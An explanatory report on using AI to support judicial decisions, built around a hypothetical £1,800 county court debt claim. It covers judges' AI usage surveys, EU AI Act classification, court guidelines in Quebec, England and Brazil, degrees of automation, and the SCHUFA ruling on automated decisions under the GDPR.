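# AI Support for Judicial Decisions: How Much to Automate, How Judges Oversee It, and What Must Be Explained

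## How courts decide cases and where AI enters

Courts have long used software to register filings, schedule hearings and search case law. Some have added programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, judges in many countries have also begun to use language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can summarise, answer questions and draft documents. Most of these uses are decision support, in which the software gives a judge or court officer information, a recommendation or a draft, and a person formally decides. In a few procedures, the software's output binds the parties without a person deciding. How much of a case software can properly take over depends on the tasks involved in deciding it, and an ordinary debt claim includes nearly all of those tasks.

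### One debt claim, from filing to appeal

Suppose a kitchen fitter in England says a customer owes him £1,800 on an invoice. The customer says she paid £600 of it in cash and that he fitted the worktop badly. He files his claim in the county court. The court's non-family cases typically concern debts like this one, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Guide to Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2025). At intake, staff or a program checks that the form is complete and the fee is paid, and the court sends the claim to the customer.

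If she ignores it, the fitter can ask for a default judgment, which is a judgment for the claimant based only on the defendant's failure to respond. Court staff can enter it without a judge looking at the invoice.

She does respond, so the court allocates the case to a procedure that fits its value and difficulty. This one goes to the small claims track, where hearings are short and fairly informal. The judge reads the file, which contains the invoice, some photographs, a bank statement and a string of text messages. At the hearing, the judge finds the facts. Nobody wrote a receipt for the £600, so the judge must decide whose account is more probable. Finding and applying the law is easier here, because consumer law requires a trader to work with reasonable care and skill and allows a price reduction if he doesn't. The judge then chooses the outcome. Suppose the judge believes the customer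 about the cash and takes £300 off for the worktop, which leaves £900 to pay. Nothing in the file sets the reduction at £300, and another careful judge might have chosen £200 or £450. The judge gives reasons, and the losing side may ask for permission to appeal to a more senior judge, who will normally work from those reasons without hearing the witnesses again.

How much each stage matters depends on the court. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025), in *Interacting with AI at Work*, held focus groups with twelve UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. Appeal judges found it tedious to set out facts that a lower court had already settled and would gladly give that task to software. Finding the facts is much of the job for first-instance judges, who hear a case first, and a judge who mostly handles county court cases wanted humans to keep doing it. Only one of the twelve sat in the county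 court, so the study is weak evidence about the court where the fitter's claim belongs.

### Why courts want to automate

Very few claims get as far as the fitter's. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reports 571,250 new claims from April to June 2026, the most in any quarter since the series began in 2009. Of these, 245,000 were for less than £500. The courts issued 368,000 judgments, 94% of them by default. The Law Gazette reported that defendants contested 82,000 claims in the same quarter and that 12,000 claims went to trial. These counts describe different claims, because a claim filed in May will not reach trial by June, but the proportions were similar in the last quarter of 2025. For that quarter, the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) recorded 454,000 claims, 65,000 defences and 13,000 trials. Defendants contest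 roughly one claim in seven, and two or three in a hundred go to trial.

Those who do want a trial face a long wait, and the median small claim took 41 weeks from issue to trial in the spring of 2026. Cost stops other people from suing at all. One judge told Solovey and colleagues that a small claim is not worth bringing if it needs a lawyer. Another judge estimated that a short summary of the paperwork with a suggested answer would save a tenth of the working day. Courts outside England have similar problems. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes courts in many countries taking up AI while facing long backlogs and too few judges.

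Most claims are uncontested, and there is hardly any judge's time left to save on those. The 41-week wait affects people with disputed claims, whose cases need somebody to read the file and hear the witnesses. Automating default judgments may well cut a court's staff costs, but it shortens the queue for trial only if the court spends the savings on hearing disputed cases.

### Three kinds of software

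The oldest kind follows fixed "if this, then that" rules that lawyers and programmers write in advance. If the deadline has passed, the record shows that the claim was delivered and no response has arrived, the program offers the fitter a default judgment. It can also calculate interest, which on £1,800 at 8% a year is about 39 pence a day. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone can trace which rule produced it. The program can't help with the worktop unless a person has already looked at the photographs and typed in "defective".

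To build a statistical score, a developer collects past claims with known outcomes and describes each by features such as the amount, the type of claimant and whether the defendant had a lawyer. A program then finds the feature weights that best fit those outcomes. Logistic regression, a common method, adds the weighted features into a sum z and converts it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An output of 0.7 for the fitter would mean that claimants won about 70 of every 100 past claims that looked like his. The best-known example in courts is the risk score in criminal cases, which estimates the chance that a person will, for example, miss court or be arrested again. For the debt claim, a score might help the court predict which cases will settle and so how many hearings to list. The text messages would affect the score only if the developer had found a way to turn them into a feature.

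Language models are the newest kind. On its own, a model composes text from patterns in its training data and may cite a court case that does not exist. The versions sold for legal work therefore usually add a search step. The program splits the documents into passages, finds those that best match the question and passes them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. If asked for evidence of a cash payment, such a tool could find a £600 withdrawal on the bank statement and a text the fitter sent that evening. The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, list other tasks that fit this file, including extracting names, dates and amounts, and placing each of the defendant's answers beside the argument it addresses.

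CEPEJ divides these models' hallucinations into output that contradicts the source and output that adds something false to it. Having a model search for sources before it answers helps mainly against invented authorities. It helps less when the model has the right document but misstates it. One of the UK judges asked a chatbot about a familiar point of law, and it found the right case but summarised it as deciding the opposite. A US judge heard from a colleague about an AI-generated transcript summary that included a witness who never testified. These are anecdotes about tools from 2025 or earlier, and establishing how often such errors happen would take trials of the tools.

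Courts used specialised tools well before chatbots. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) mentions Prometea and Victor. The Buenos Aires prosecutor's office has used Prometea since 2017 to automate repetitive steps and draft opinions where precedent is settled. Since 2019, Victor has helped Brazil's Federal Supreme Court check whether appeals are admissible. Colombia's Constitutional Court has used PretorIA since 2021 to search for information when it selects cases for review.

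### Who decides, and what counts as a reason

Under partial automation, software performs some of the steps and a person makes the decision. The fitter's case is partly automated if a program extracts the amounts and drafts a chronology, and the judge then rules on the £600. Under full automation, software produces a binding outcome in an individual case without a person deciding it. A tool's sophistication is a poor guide to how much it decides. A program that entered the default judgment by itself on the day the deadline passed would be full automation, even if it used only fixed rules. A language model that only drafts for a judge is partial automation, however sophisticated it is.

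Human oversight consists of the arrangements that let a competent person understand, check, reject or stop what the software does. A signature at the end is not oversight if the person signing had neither the time nor the information to disagree.

An explanation of the output is easy to confuse with judicial reasons. The explanation is an account of why the software produced this result from these inputs. Judicial reasons are the judge's stated justification of the decision in facts and law, which the parties can contest on appeal. Suppose a program gives the fitter's claim a score of 0.7, and the explanation is that a written invoice raised the score and the customer's lack of a lawyer raised it further. That may be an accurate account of the score. But if the customer asks why she must pay, "people without lawyers usually lose" is not a legal reason, and a judge who wrote it down would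 give her grounds for appeal. She is owed reasons that either side can challenge at each step, such as these: the judge accepts that she paid £600, because the withdrawal and the text message fit her story; the photographs show a gap along the wall; the law allows a reduction for poor work; and £300 is a fair figure.

A judge who decides without software can also give complete reasons, even though there is no output to explain. Language models blur the distinction between giving reasons for a decision and explaining an output because, when asked to justify a result, they write text that closely resembles judicial reasons. That text is another output. It need not describe how the model reached the result, and it becomes the judge's reasoning only if the judge has worked through the evidence and agrees. CEPEJ says that systems should give understandable explanations of their results and, separately,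 that parties have a right to know which elements of a decision had AI assistance.

### What a judgment needs beyond a good prediction

These distinctions may still matter as the software improves, an idea that *Judge AI* (2026) tests fairly directly. The researchers gave a language model cases that a group of human judges had already decided in an experiment, under nearly identical conditions. The model applied precedent more accurately than the judges had, but it was about as formalistic as a group of students who had also taken part, and few people would consider those students qualified to be judges. *Judge AI* leaves open whether the model was better or worse than the judges, and suggests that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judging is.

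People go to court for more than an accurate decision. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. For the customer, this means a decision-maker who answers to neither the fitter nor the ministry that funds the court, and a chance to tell her side, without which the £600 might never come up. She also needs reasons for the decision and a way to appeal using them. Even a correct forecast that she will probably lose gives her none of this.

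Opinion is divided on whether a human being has to provide these things. CEPEJ holds that access to a human judge must always remain and that the output of generative AI must never be binding. The International Association of Judges' *AI in judicial systems* reports that Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, also treats access to a human judge as essential to judicial independence. The judges who spoke to Solovey and colleagues had more varied views. Several stressed that losers accept a result more easily when a person has listened to them, and one thought society might insist on a human decision about removing children from their families even if AI decided better. One judge could imagine a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool settling a £500 dispute over a used car. Another thought that human involvement in sentencing does harm for most minor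 offences because it lets in personal preference.

Courts already decide hundreds of thousands of claims a quarter by default judgment, without hearing the defendant, and few lawyers regard that as scandalous in itself. The law protects the defendant's chance to be heard and accepts that many people will not take it. An automated procedure for small debts could be defended on similar grounds, provided defendants have a real chance to be heard. That argument does not apply to the fitter's customer, who has asked for a hearing.

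### How many judges use AI

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the US federal courts. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues drew a random sample of 502 from 1,738 judges, with each type of judge in proportion. They surveyed the sample in December 2025, and 112 judges replied (22.3%). Linna said that, to the team's knowledge, this was the first study of federal judges' AI use based on a random sample (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026).

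Of the judges who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. On a later question, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen judges who had just reported using some tool. So roughly half to three-fifths of respondents use AI, depending on what a judge counts as use. The most common purpose was legal research, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Only 4.5% used AI to inform decisions, 1.8% to draft orders, opinions and other documents filed in cases, and 1.8% (two of 110 judges) to make decisions.

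Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at about nine percentage points, which covers only random sampling error. Nearly four in five of the judges they approached did not answer, and those judges may use AI less than the ones who did, or may prefer not to say. Only six appeals court judges replied, too few to support any claim about that group. Judges reported more legal research with AI by others in their chambers (39.8%) than by themselves, but they cannot always see what their clerks do, and some admitted that they did not know.

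UNESCO's survey is broader and older than the American one. Gutiérrez and Peralta date it to the end of 2023 and count 563 respondents in 96 countries. Of these, 44% had used AI tools at work, half of them only once or about monthly. UNESCO (2024) reports that 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. The Stimson Center's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* reports that 55% put AI output into their work, typically after editing it, and that 6% used it unchecked. UNESCO recruited respondents through its own network, which includes prosecutors, lawyers and legal researchers as well as judges, so the 44% is not an estimate for the world's judges. Comparing it with the American 61.6% does not show a trend either, because the two surveys asked different people.

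Institutions report a similar pattern. In October 2025 CEPEJ asked 43 European states about generative AI in their courts, and 46% of the 33 that answered confirmed some use, mostly to summarise documents and help with editing. None reported using it to quantify the likely outcome of a case.

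## Choosing which court tasks to automate

Courts most often report using AI for research, summaries and editing, which anyone with an account can get from a general chatbot. A court may do well to start with these uses, but convenience is a weak reason to choose them. To choose deliberately, a court has to break its work into tasks small enough to assess separately. Handling debt claims, for example, includes both counting days, which a program does perfectly, and deciding whether to believe a fitter's customer about a disputed £600.

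### What to ask of each task

Whether a task suits automation depends largely on how determinate its rule is. Whether a response deadline has passed has a definite answer, but sensible judges differ on whether a trader worked with reasonable care and skill, and where they differ there is no agreed answer to test a tool against. A court can measure how determinate a rule is with little effort by having two experienced people decide the same thirty closed files separately and counting how often they agree. If they agree on 21, nobody can show that a program got the other nine right or wrong.

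A determinate rule is little help when the parties dispute the facts. Every payment reduces a debt pound for pound, but the court still has to find out whether the customer paid. Cases where the defendant never responds are trickier. She may be silent because she owes the money or because the claim went to her old address, and the file can look the same either way.

The choice also depends on how much harm an error would do, and to whom. If a transcript garbles a sentence, both sides can object. If an anonymisation tool misses the name of a witness's child, the person harmed is not a party and may never find out, so the court can't rely on complaints to reveal the tool's error rate. Software also repeats its errors, so a program that miscounts a deadline harms every defendant the mistake affects until somebody notices, whereas a clerk who makes the same mistake harms one.

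Courts can undo some errors but not others. A court can set aside a default judgment that it should never have entered, though usually only if the defendant hears of it and applies. It can't undo the publication of a person's name online or a month spent in custody. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees court administration, lists irreversible or hard-to-reverse harm among the criteria for updating the risk categories in its *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). The resolution specifically mentions software that automatically moves a case forward.

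A tool saves time only if checking and repairing its output takes less time than doing the task without it. In symbols, this means c + r × d < p, where c is the minutes needed to check the output properly, r the share of outputs that need repair, d the minutes each repair takes and p the minutes a person needs to do the task alone. Suppose a judge takes 60 minutes to summarise a file and 45 to check a machine's summary against it, and one summary in five needs 30 minutes of repair. Using the tool then takes an average of 51 minutes, saving nine. Checking is quick when errors are visible in the output, such as a citation that matches no source. But a judge can notice that a summary omits a text message only by reading the file, which is most of the work of summarising it. *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, the 2026 guidelines on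 generative AI from the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec, warns judges that checking can cancel the apparent gain.

The last consideration is how well people do the task now. A court may well have no figure for this, but it can estimate one by sampling. If a second reader checks 200 judgments that staff have anonymised and finds missed names in six of them, the error rate in the sample is 3%, although the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6% because the sample is small. A tool that misses names in 2% of judgments might then be an improvement, even though a court that expected perfection would reject it.

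Courts should not add these answers up as scores, because a task could then rate well for being quick to check even though its errors can't be reversed. If the rule is vague or the facts are in dispute, the court can't establish that the output is right, however much time automation saves. If the answer is clear but an error would be permanent, a person should check the output before it takes effect. Where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, checking a sample afterwards may be enough.

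### How the EU AI Act sorts court software

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies software by its provider's intended purpose. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name, so a court that builds its own tool is a provider. A court can also become a provider by turning a general chatbot into a tool for a high-risk purpose. High-risk systems are legal but face the Act's strictest duties.

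The first step is to decide whether the program is an AI system. Software that only executes rules written by people does not meet the definition, so a fixed-rule program that enters default judgment the day after a deadline may fall entirely outside the Act, even though it is fully automated.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI in eight areas. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, excludes purely ancillary administrative work that doesn't affect the administration of justice in individual cases.

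A system within point 8(a) can still avoid the high-risk category under Article 6(3), if its provider can show that it meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
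- it performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

None of these applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their behaviour. The law firm Cuatrecasas points out in *Draft guidelines AI systems* that a listed system that does this is always high-risk.

A high-risk AI system does not stop being high-risk because "the judge always decides", an assurance common in descriptions of court AI. The European Commission reasons in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. Such involvement may help to show that a task is preparatory, but requiring it is not enough to exempt a system. Human oversight is itself one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, under Article 14.

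In its examples for courts, the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* would classify a system as high-risk if it drafts judgments or parts of them, especially the reasoning. The same applies to a system that drafts small claims decisions, or payment orders where nobody disputes the debt, even if it works from structured data and legal templates. The Commission allows no exemption for these drafts because they are so close to the decision. By the questions above, undisputed payment orders are among the easiest court tasks to automate, since the rule is clear and the debtor can object. But the classification is based on the draft's influence on a binding order, so it would be the same even if the drafts were nearly always right.

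Tasks further from the decision mostly fall outside point 8(a). According to the Commission, these include transcription, chatbots that tell the public about deadlines, assignment of cases to judges by workload or specialism, anonymisation, and chronologies that only organise events documented in the evidence. Other tools fall within the point, or might, but qualify for an exemption. They include a program that sorts new claims by type, a case-law database that summarises its results, and a checker that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts the draft doesn't address. The claim sorter loses the exemption if it goes beyond technical checks and recommends whether a case is admissible, even if staff review the recommendation later.

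Providers can't avoid the rules by splitting a tool into parts that are harmless on their own. In one example, a tool extracts facts from a claim, finds similar past cases and suggests text for the decision. Extracting the facts could be exempt by itself as a preparatory task, but the whole tool is high-risk because its combined output may influence the result.

Some of these distinctions look hard to maintain in practice. Searching case law by topic is exempt or outside the point, while a tool that analyses the facts of a case and selects precedents to fit them is high-risk. But if a search box accepts ordinary sentences, a judge can enter the facts of a case ("contractor fitted worktop badly, customer paid part in cash") as easily as a topic ("consumer contracts"). The classification depends on the purpose the provider intended, which the judge may not know.

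The classification is also a weak guide to harm. The Commission accepts that transcription errors may affect fundamental rights, but it leaves transcription out of the high-risk category because the software evaluates nothing. A missing "not" in a witness's answer could do more damage than a badly drafted payment order. A court should therefore treat the Act's category as a legal minimum and assess the risk itself.

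### Status of the guidelines and dates

The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt a final version by the end of the year. The examples may change before adoption. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

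The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on Annex III systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, has postponed that date to 2 December 2027, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The duties for high-risk systems that are products or safety components of products start on 2 August 2028, but that date will rarely matter to a court.

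Older systems follow a separate timetable. Under Article 111 of the 2024 text, a high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. The Omnibus moved other dates, so a court that plans around 2030 should confirm that deadline in the amended text. A court that signs a five-year contract for a drafting tool today will still be using it after both dates, so it should ask the supplier now which category the tool is in and what the supplier will do to comply.

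### Where courts draw the line themselves

Courts have also been writing rules of their own, and these differ more than their shared language about human judges suggests.

Quebec's guidelines on judges' use of generative AI are among the strictest. The province's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts share these guidelines, which their chief judges signed on 31 August 2026. *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec, 2026) explains that they are recommendations. They advise judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, weighing evidence or writing any part of the analysis that justifies a decision. Judges may consider using it to build a chronology of events they have already identified, find information in a specific document or write a strictly descriptive summary. The guidelines draw the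 line between descriptive selection (who said what, and in what order) and normative selection (what is relevant or credible).

That boundary is less firm than it sounds, because anyone who reduces 200 pages to two has to decide which material matters less. A chronology of dates the judge has picked avoids this problem, but a general summary of a witness's evidence doesn't. The confidentiality rules narrow the permitted uses further, because judges should not enter draft judgments, notes on a current case or identifiable data. The courts admit that very little material from deliberations falls outside those categories.

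Quebec's caution comes partly from a lack of suitable tools. The courts had no authorised, secure system of their own when they wrote the guidelines, although 22 volunteer judges had tested AI agents between December 2025 and March 2026 (Superior Court of Québec, *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project*, 2026). With better tools, the courts might relax the rules on data, but not obviously the rule on reasons, which rests on the view that judging is exclusively human, however sophisticated the system.

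In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, of 9 October 2026, presents AI as support for judges' decisions, never a replacement. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine outcomes or displace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. Approved tools must keep data in the UK and have web access switched off. The judiciary has piloted uses including summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies and document analysis. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) says that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. If judges take that literally, c in the inequality above is never zero, even for a routine chronology.

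The word "displace" can be read in different ways. If a judge decides a case and then has a tool write up the reasons, one could argue either that the tool has displaced nothing or that the judge has handed over the step that exposes weak reasoning. None of the reported pilots involve drafting reasons, which suggests caution but does not settle the question.

Brazil's CNJ resolution bans some uses of AI and divides the rest into high and low risk. CNJ's *Anexo da Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) lists producing text to help a judge write a decision as low risk, provided that the judge supervises it, settles the final version and gives the instructions, especially on preliminary points and the merits. Reaching a conclusion about how the law applies to particular facts is high risk, and so is weighing evidence in contested cases. High-risk tools need an impact assessment, audits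 and continuous monitoring. Judges may not use private chatbots from outside the court system for high-risk purposes.

These rules would treat the fitter's case very differently. Suppose the judge has decided to accept the £600 payment, has settled the reasons, and asks a language model to write up the decision and reasons in two paragraphs. This is low risk in Brazil, but in Quebec the judge should not do it. Under the Commission's reading, software meant for such drafting would be high-risk but lawful, while a tool that only polished two paragraphs the judge had written would be exempt. In England and Wales, the answer would depend on whether the court had approved the tool for that use. Now suppose the judge instead asks the same model who should win and why. Quebec's guidelines rule this out, as does the English statement if the judge adopts the answer as the decision. In Brazil, the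 task becomes high-risk.

The disagreement depends on whether judges finish deciding before they start writing. Some judges find, halfway through a judgment, that they can't justify the result they had in mind. If that happens often in disputed cases, a tool that writes fluent reasons for whatever conclusion it receives removes a useful check. If the reasons only record a settled decision, having software write them does little harm. None of these rules comes with evidence on how often judges change their minds while writing, but a court could ask its own judges. Quebec's optional self-assessment includes a question on whether the judge worked out an analysis before opening the tool, which guards against this danger. The risk is lower for uncontested payment orders, which involve hardly any reasoning.

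Courts also differ on research and disclosure. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which the English statement complements, suggests how judges can limit the risks. According to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, the guidance accepts AI for summaries and administrative tasks but advises against using it for legal research or analysis. Brazil, however, treats finding relevant precedents as low risk. A Brazilian judge may choose whether to mention AI drafting in the decision, though the court's system must log it. The Council of Europe's CEPEJ guidelines, by contrast, require openness about it.

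UNESCO's guidelines, due for launch in London on 4 December 2025, are more general. They set out 15 principles, with recommendations for courts and individual judges. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* describes them as a benchmark for national and regional standards. They prioritize human oversight and auditability, which all the courts above would endorse, so they do little to resolve the disagreement between Quebec and Brazil about two paragraphs of reasons.

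### Ten tasks in one court

The table uses the example of a first-instance court in an EU country that hears both debt claims and bail applications. It applies the Act as interpreted in the Commission's draft, and the last column follows from the questions at the start of this section.

| Task | Under the AI Act | What the court should do |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Outside point 8(a) | Automate, keep the recording, correct on request |
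| Anonymisation | Outside point 8(a) | Let software mark names and a person check before publication |
| Allocation to a judge | Outside, if based on workload, specialism and leave | Automate fully under a published rule |
| Translation | No court example; probably outside if it only converts text | Automate for routine letters, not for evidence or orders |
| Case search | Outside or exempt; high-risk if it selects law to fit the facts | Use it, and open every case relied on |
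| File summary | Chronology outside; selecting key arguments may be high-risk | Use it as an index to the file |
| Default review | Fixed rules probably not AI; AI-drafted orders probably high-risk | Automate date and fee checks, send doubtful service to staff |
| Bail score | High-risk, with no exemption; possibly banned | Keep out unless a local trial shows a benefit |
| Draft reasons | High-risk | Judge writes in disputed cases; templates for uncontested orders |
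| Credibility assessment | High-risk | Leave to the judge |

Transcription suits software because the transcript can be checked against the recording. Nobody needs to check every line, as long as a party or an appeal judge who relies on a passage can listen to it. Brazil is stricter and requires a responsible person to do a final review. The table sets a higher level of checking for anonymisation, although it looks even more clerical, because publication is permanent and the people harmed by mistakes are often outside the case. Judgments about children or sexual offences justify a full second reading, while checking a sample may be enough for company disputes.

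Allocating cases to judges is the only task here that the court can fully automate. The rule can be exact, and staff can reassign a case before the hearing if something goes wrong. The main danger is that somebody steers a case towards a favoured judge, and a published rule with a log of allocations guards against that better than discretion does. The case for full automation covers only the choice of judge. A program that also decided whether the court had jurisdiction, or whether one judge or three should sit, would be making legal assessments, and the European Commission says the program could then be classified differently.

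The person who needs a translation can't check it. A defendant who reads a poor translation of a hearing notice may come on the wrong day, so even routine letters should give the date and place in a fixed, tested format. For witness statements and orders, a qualified translator must check the text anyway, so the court should find out whether correcting a machine translation is faster than translating from scratch.

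When AI searches for cases, a judge can catch a false citation quickly, but a missed precedent is harder to notice. If both sides have lawyers, one of them will probably supply the missing case. Nobody has a lawyer in the fitter's dispute, so the judge should also keep running an ordinary search. An AI summary of the file can likewise leave things out without the judge noticing. The judge can use it to find material in the file, with a page reference for every statement, but should still read the invoice, the text messages and anything else in dispute.

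When reviewing a case for default judgment, a program can check the dates, the fee and the lack of a response, but it shouldn't infer from them that the defendant received the claim. A member of staff should review the file if post has been returned, the defendant has recently changed address, or the defendant faces several identical claims. Whether the program should also enter the judgment depends on how easily a defendant can get a wrong one set aside.

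The bail score does badly on nearly every question. Days in custody can't be given back, and errors are hard to see because a court learns which released defendants failed to return but never which detained ones would have returned. The Commission's court examples don't mention bail, but a score that helps a judge assess a defendant seems to fall within point 8(a), and it profiles people, so no exemption is available. If it predicts offending from profiling or personality traits alone, Article 5 of the Act bans it. Brazil prohibits its courts from using, in the reasoning of decisions, software that predicts reoffending from people's traits or behaviour. The best argument for a score is that judges predict badly too, but a court persuaded by this needs to test it in its own courtrooms.

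For the task of drafting reasons, the table follows Quebec's rule in disputed cases and is closer to Brazil's in uncontested ones. A court with a severe backlog might reasonably use Brazil's rule in both, if its judges record their conclusions and grounds before they open the tool.

Assessing credibility stays with the judge because the court never finds out for certain whether the customer handed over £600 in cash, so it has no set of correct answers from which to train a program or calculate its error rate. Judges lack that feedback too, and may be worse at spotting lies than they think. But the customer can argue with a judge who doubts the text message, and she can appeal against the judge's reasons for disbelieving her.

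## Limiting how far the tool reaches into the decision

A court that has chosen a task for software must also decide how far the software may go toward deciding the case. A tool that "helps the judge with the file" could find a bank statement or propose who should win. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* (Strikaitė-Latušinskaja, 2025) distinguishes AI that supports the judge from AI that replaces the judge, and finds that European policy accepts only the supporting kind. This distinction is too coarse to guide a court, because a tool that searches the file and a tool that drafts the whole judgment both count as support.

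### Six degrees of reach

The kitchen fitter's £1,800 claim depends on the disputed £600 and the worktop. Software could find documents in the file, summarise them, flag defects, recommend an outcome, draft the judgment or issue it.

If the judge asks only for evidence of a cash payment, the program might return the bank withdrawal and the fitter's text message. The judge still reads both, hears the witnesses and decides, but can't see what the search missed. If the customer also texted "envelope is on the side", a search for payments may miss that message, and two good results make the search feel complete. In a file as short as the fitter's, the judge can read everything. *L'intelligenza artificiale e il lavoro del giudice* (De Robbio, 2026) lists AI-run search and databases among the risks to judicial independence. Whoever sets the ranking influences which precedents judges read first.

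A summary replaces some of the judge's reading of the case file. The judge still weighs the evidence, but only after a person or a tool has selected and worded it. One summary might read, "The defendant alleges a cash payment but has produced no receipt." Another might read, "The defendant withdrew £600 on the day of the alleged payment, and the claimant texted her that evening." Both are accurate, so checking them against the file reveals no error, but a judge who reads the first will probably begin the hearing with more doubt about the defendant.

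Software that flags defects compares the file with a list of what it should contain. It might report that the claim form has no date, that there is no receipt for the £600 and that no expert has inspected the worktop. The judge decides whether any of this matters. The missing date may be a real defect. But the law doesn't require a receipt for cash, and a judge in a small claim can believe the customer without one. Flagging the missing receipt therefore makes a disputed fact look like her failure to follow a rule. People without lawyers tend to file untidier papers, so they will get more flags. There is also a risk that a judge will assume a file with no flags has been checked.

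A recommendation gives the judge an answer before the judge has worked one out. If the program proposes judgment for £1,500, deducting £300 for the worktop and nothing for the cash, the judge is free to reject it. But the judge is now deciding whether £1,500 is wrong enough to change, rather than simply what the customer owes, and a judge with doubts may adjust the figure instead of starting again from the evidence. The obvious remedy is to ask judges to record a provisional view before seeing the recommendation, though whether this works is an empirical question. Ashraf (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution*, worries instead that predictive tools built on past cases produce uniform results at the expense of the individual case. The price reduction for the worktop would be most at risk from this.

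A draft judgment gives reasons as well as a conclusion, and the judge edits it, signs it and answers for it. A fluent draft can contain findings that nobody has made, and these are easy to miss. "The claimant gave his evidence in a straightforward way" is a normal sentence in a judgment, but a language model can write it about a hearing it has no record of. Drafting doesn't always influence the decision more than recommending does, however. A tool that only writes up findings the judge has already made doesn't suggest an outcome, while even a one-line recommendation does.

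At the last degree, the program issues the order, and a judge acts in the case only if somebody objects. The program's designers influence the outcome through choices they made months earlier, such as what happens when a defendant ticks "paid in part". Some procedures for undisputed debts work this way. In the fitter's case, the program would have to choose between two people's accounts of an envelope of cash.

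A product can move between these degrees without anyone deciding that it should. A chatbot licensed to summarise may end its summary with the remark that the claimant's account appears stronger overall, which is a recommendation. To limit a tool's reach, a court therefore has to list the outputs it allows, because the change won't be visible in the product's name or the purpose stated in the contract.

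### When support becomes an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call SCHUFA, made it harder to defend the natural reading that this right applies only to the last degree, the only one at which no judge decides.

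SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, and she asked the company for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

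The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that Article 22 has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score. Everyone agreed that this calculation was automated profiling. On the third condition, the German court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that producing the score is itself the automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender is the one who grants or refuses the loan.

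The CJEU wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behaved. It seems to follow that the same score could be an automated decision when one lender uses it and only information when another does.

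Article 22 is also a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. The exceptions are explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and a law that authorises the decision and protects the person. A court can hardly rely on a contract with the defendant or on her free consent, so in practice it needs a law. According to the CJEU, that law must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision. It must also require sound statistical methods and measures against error and discrimination.

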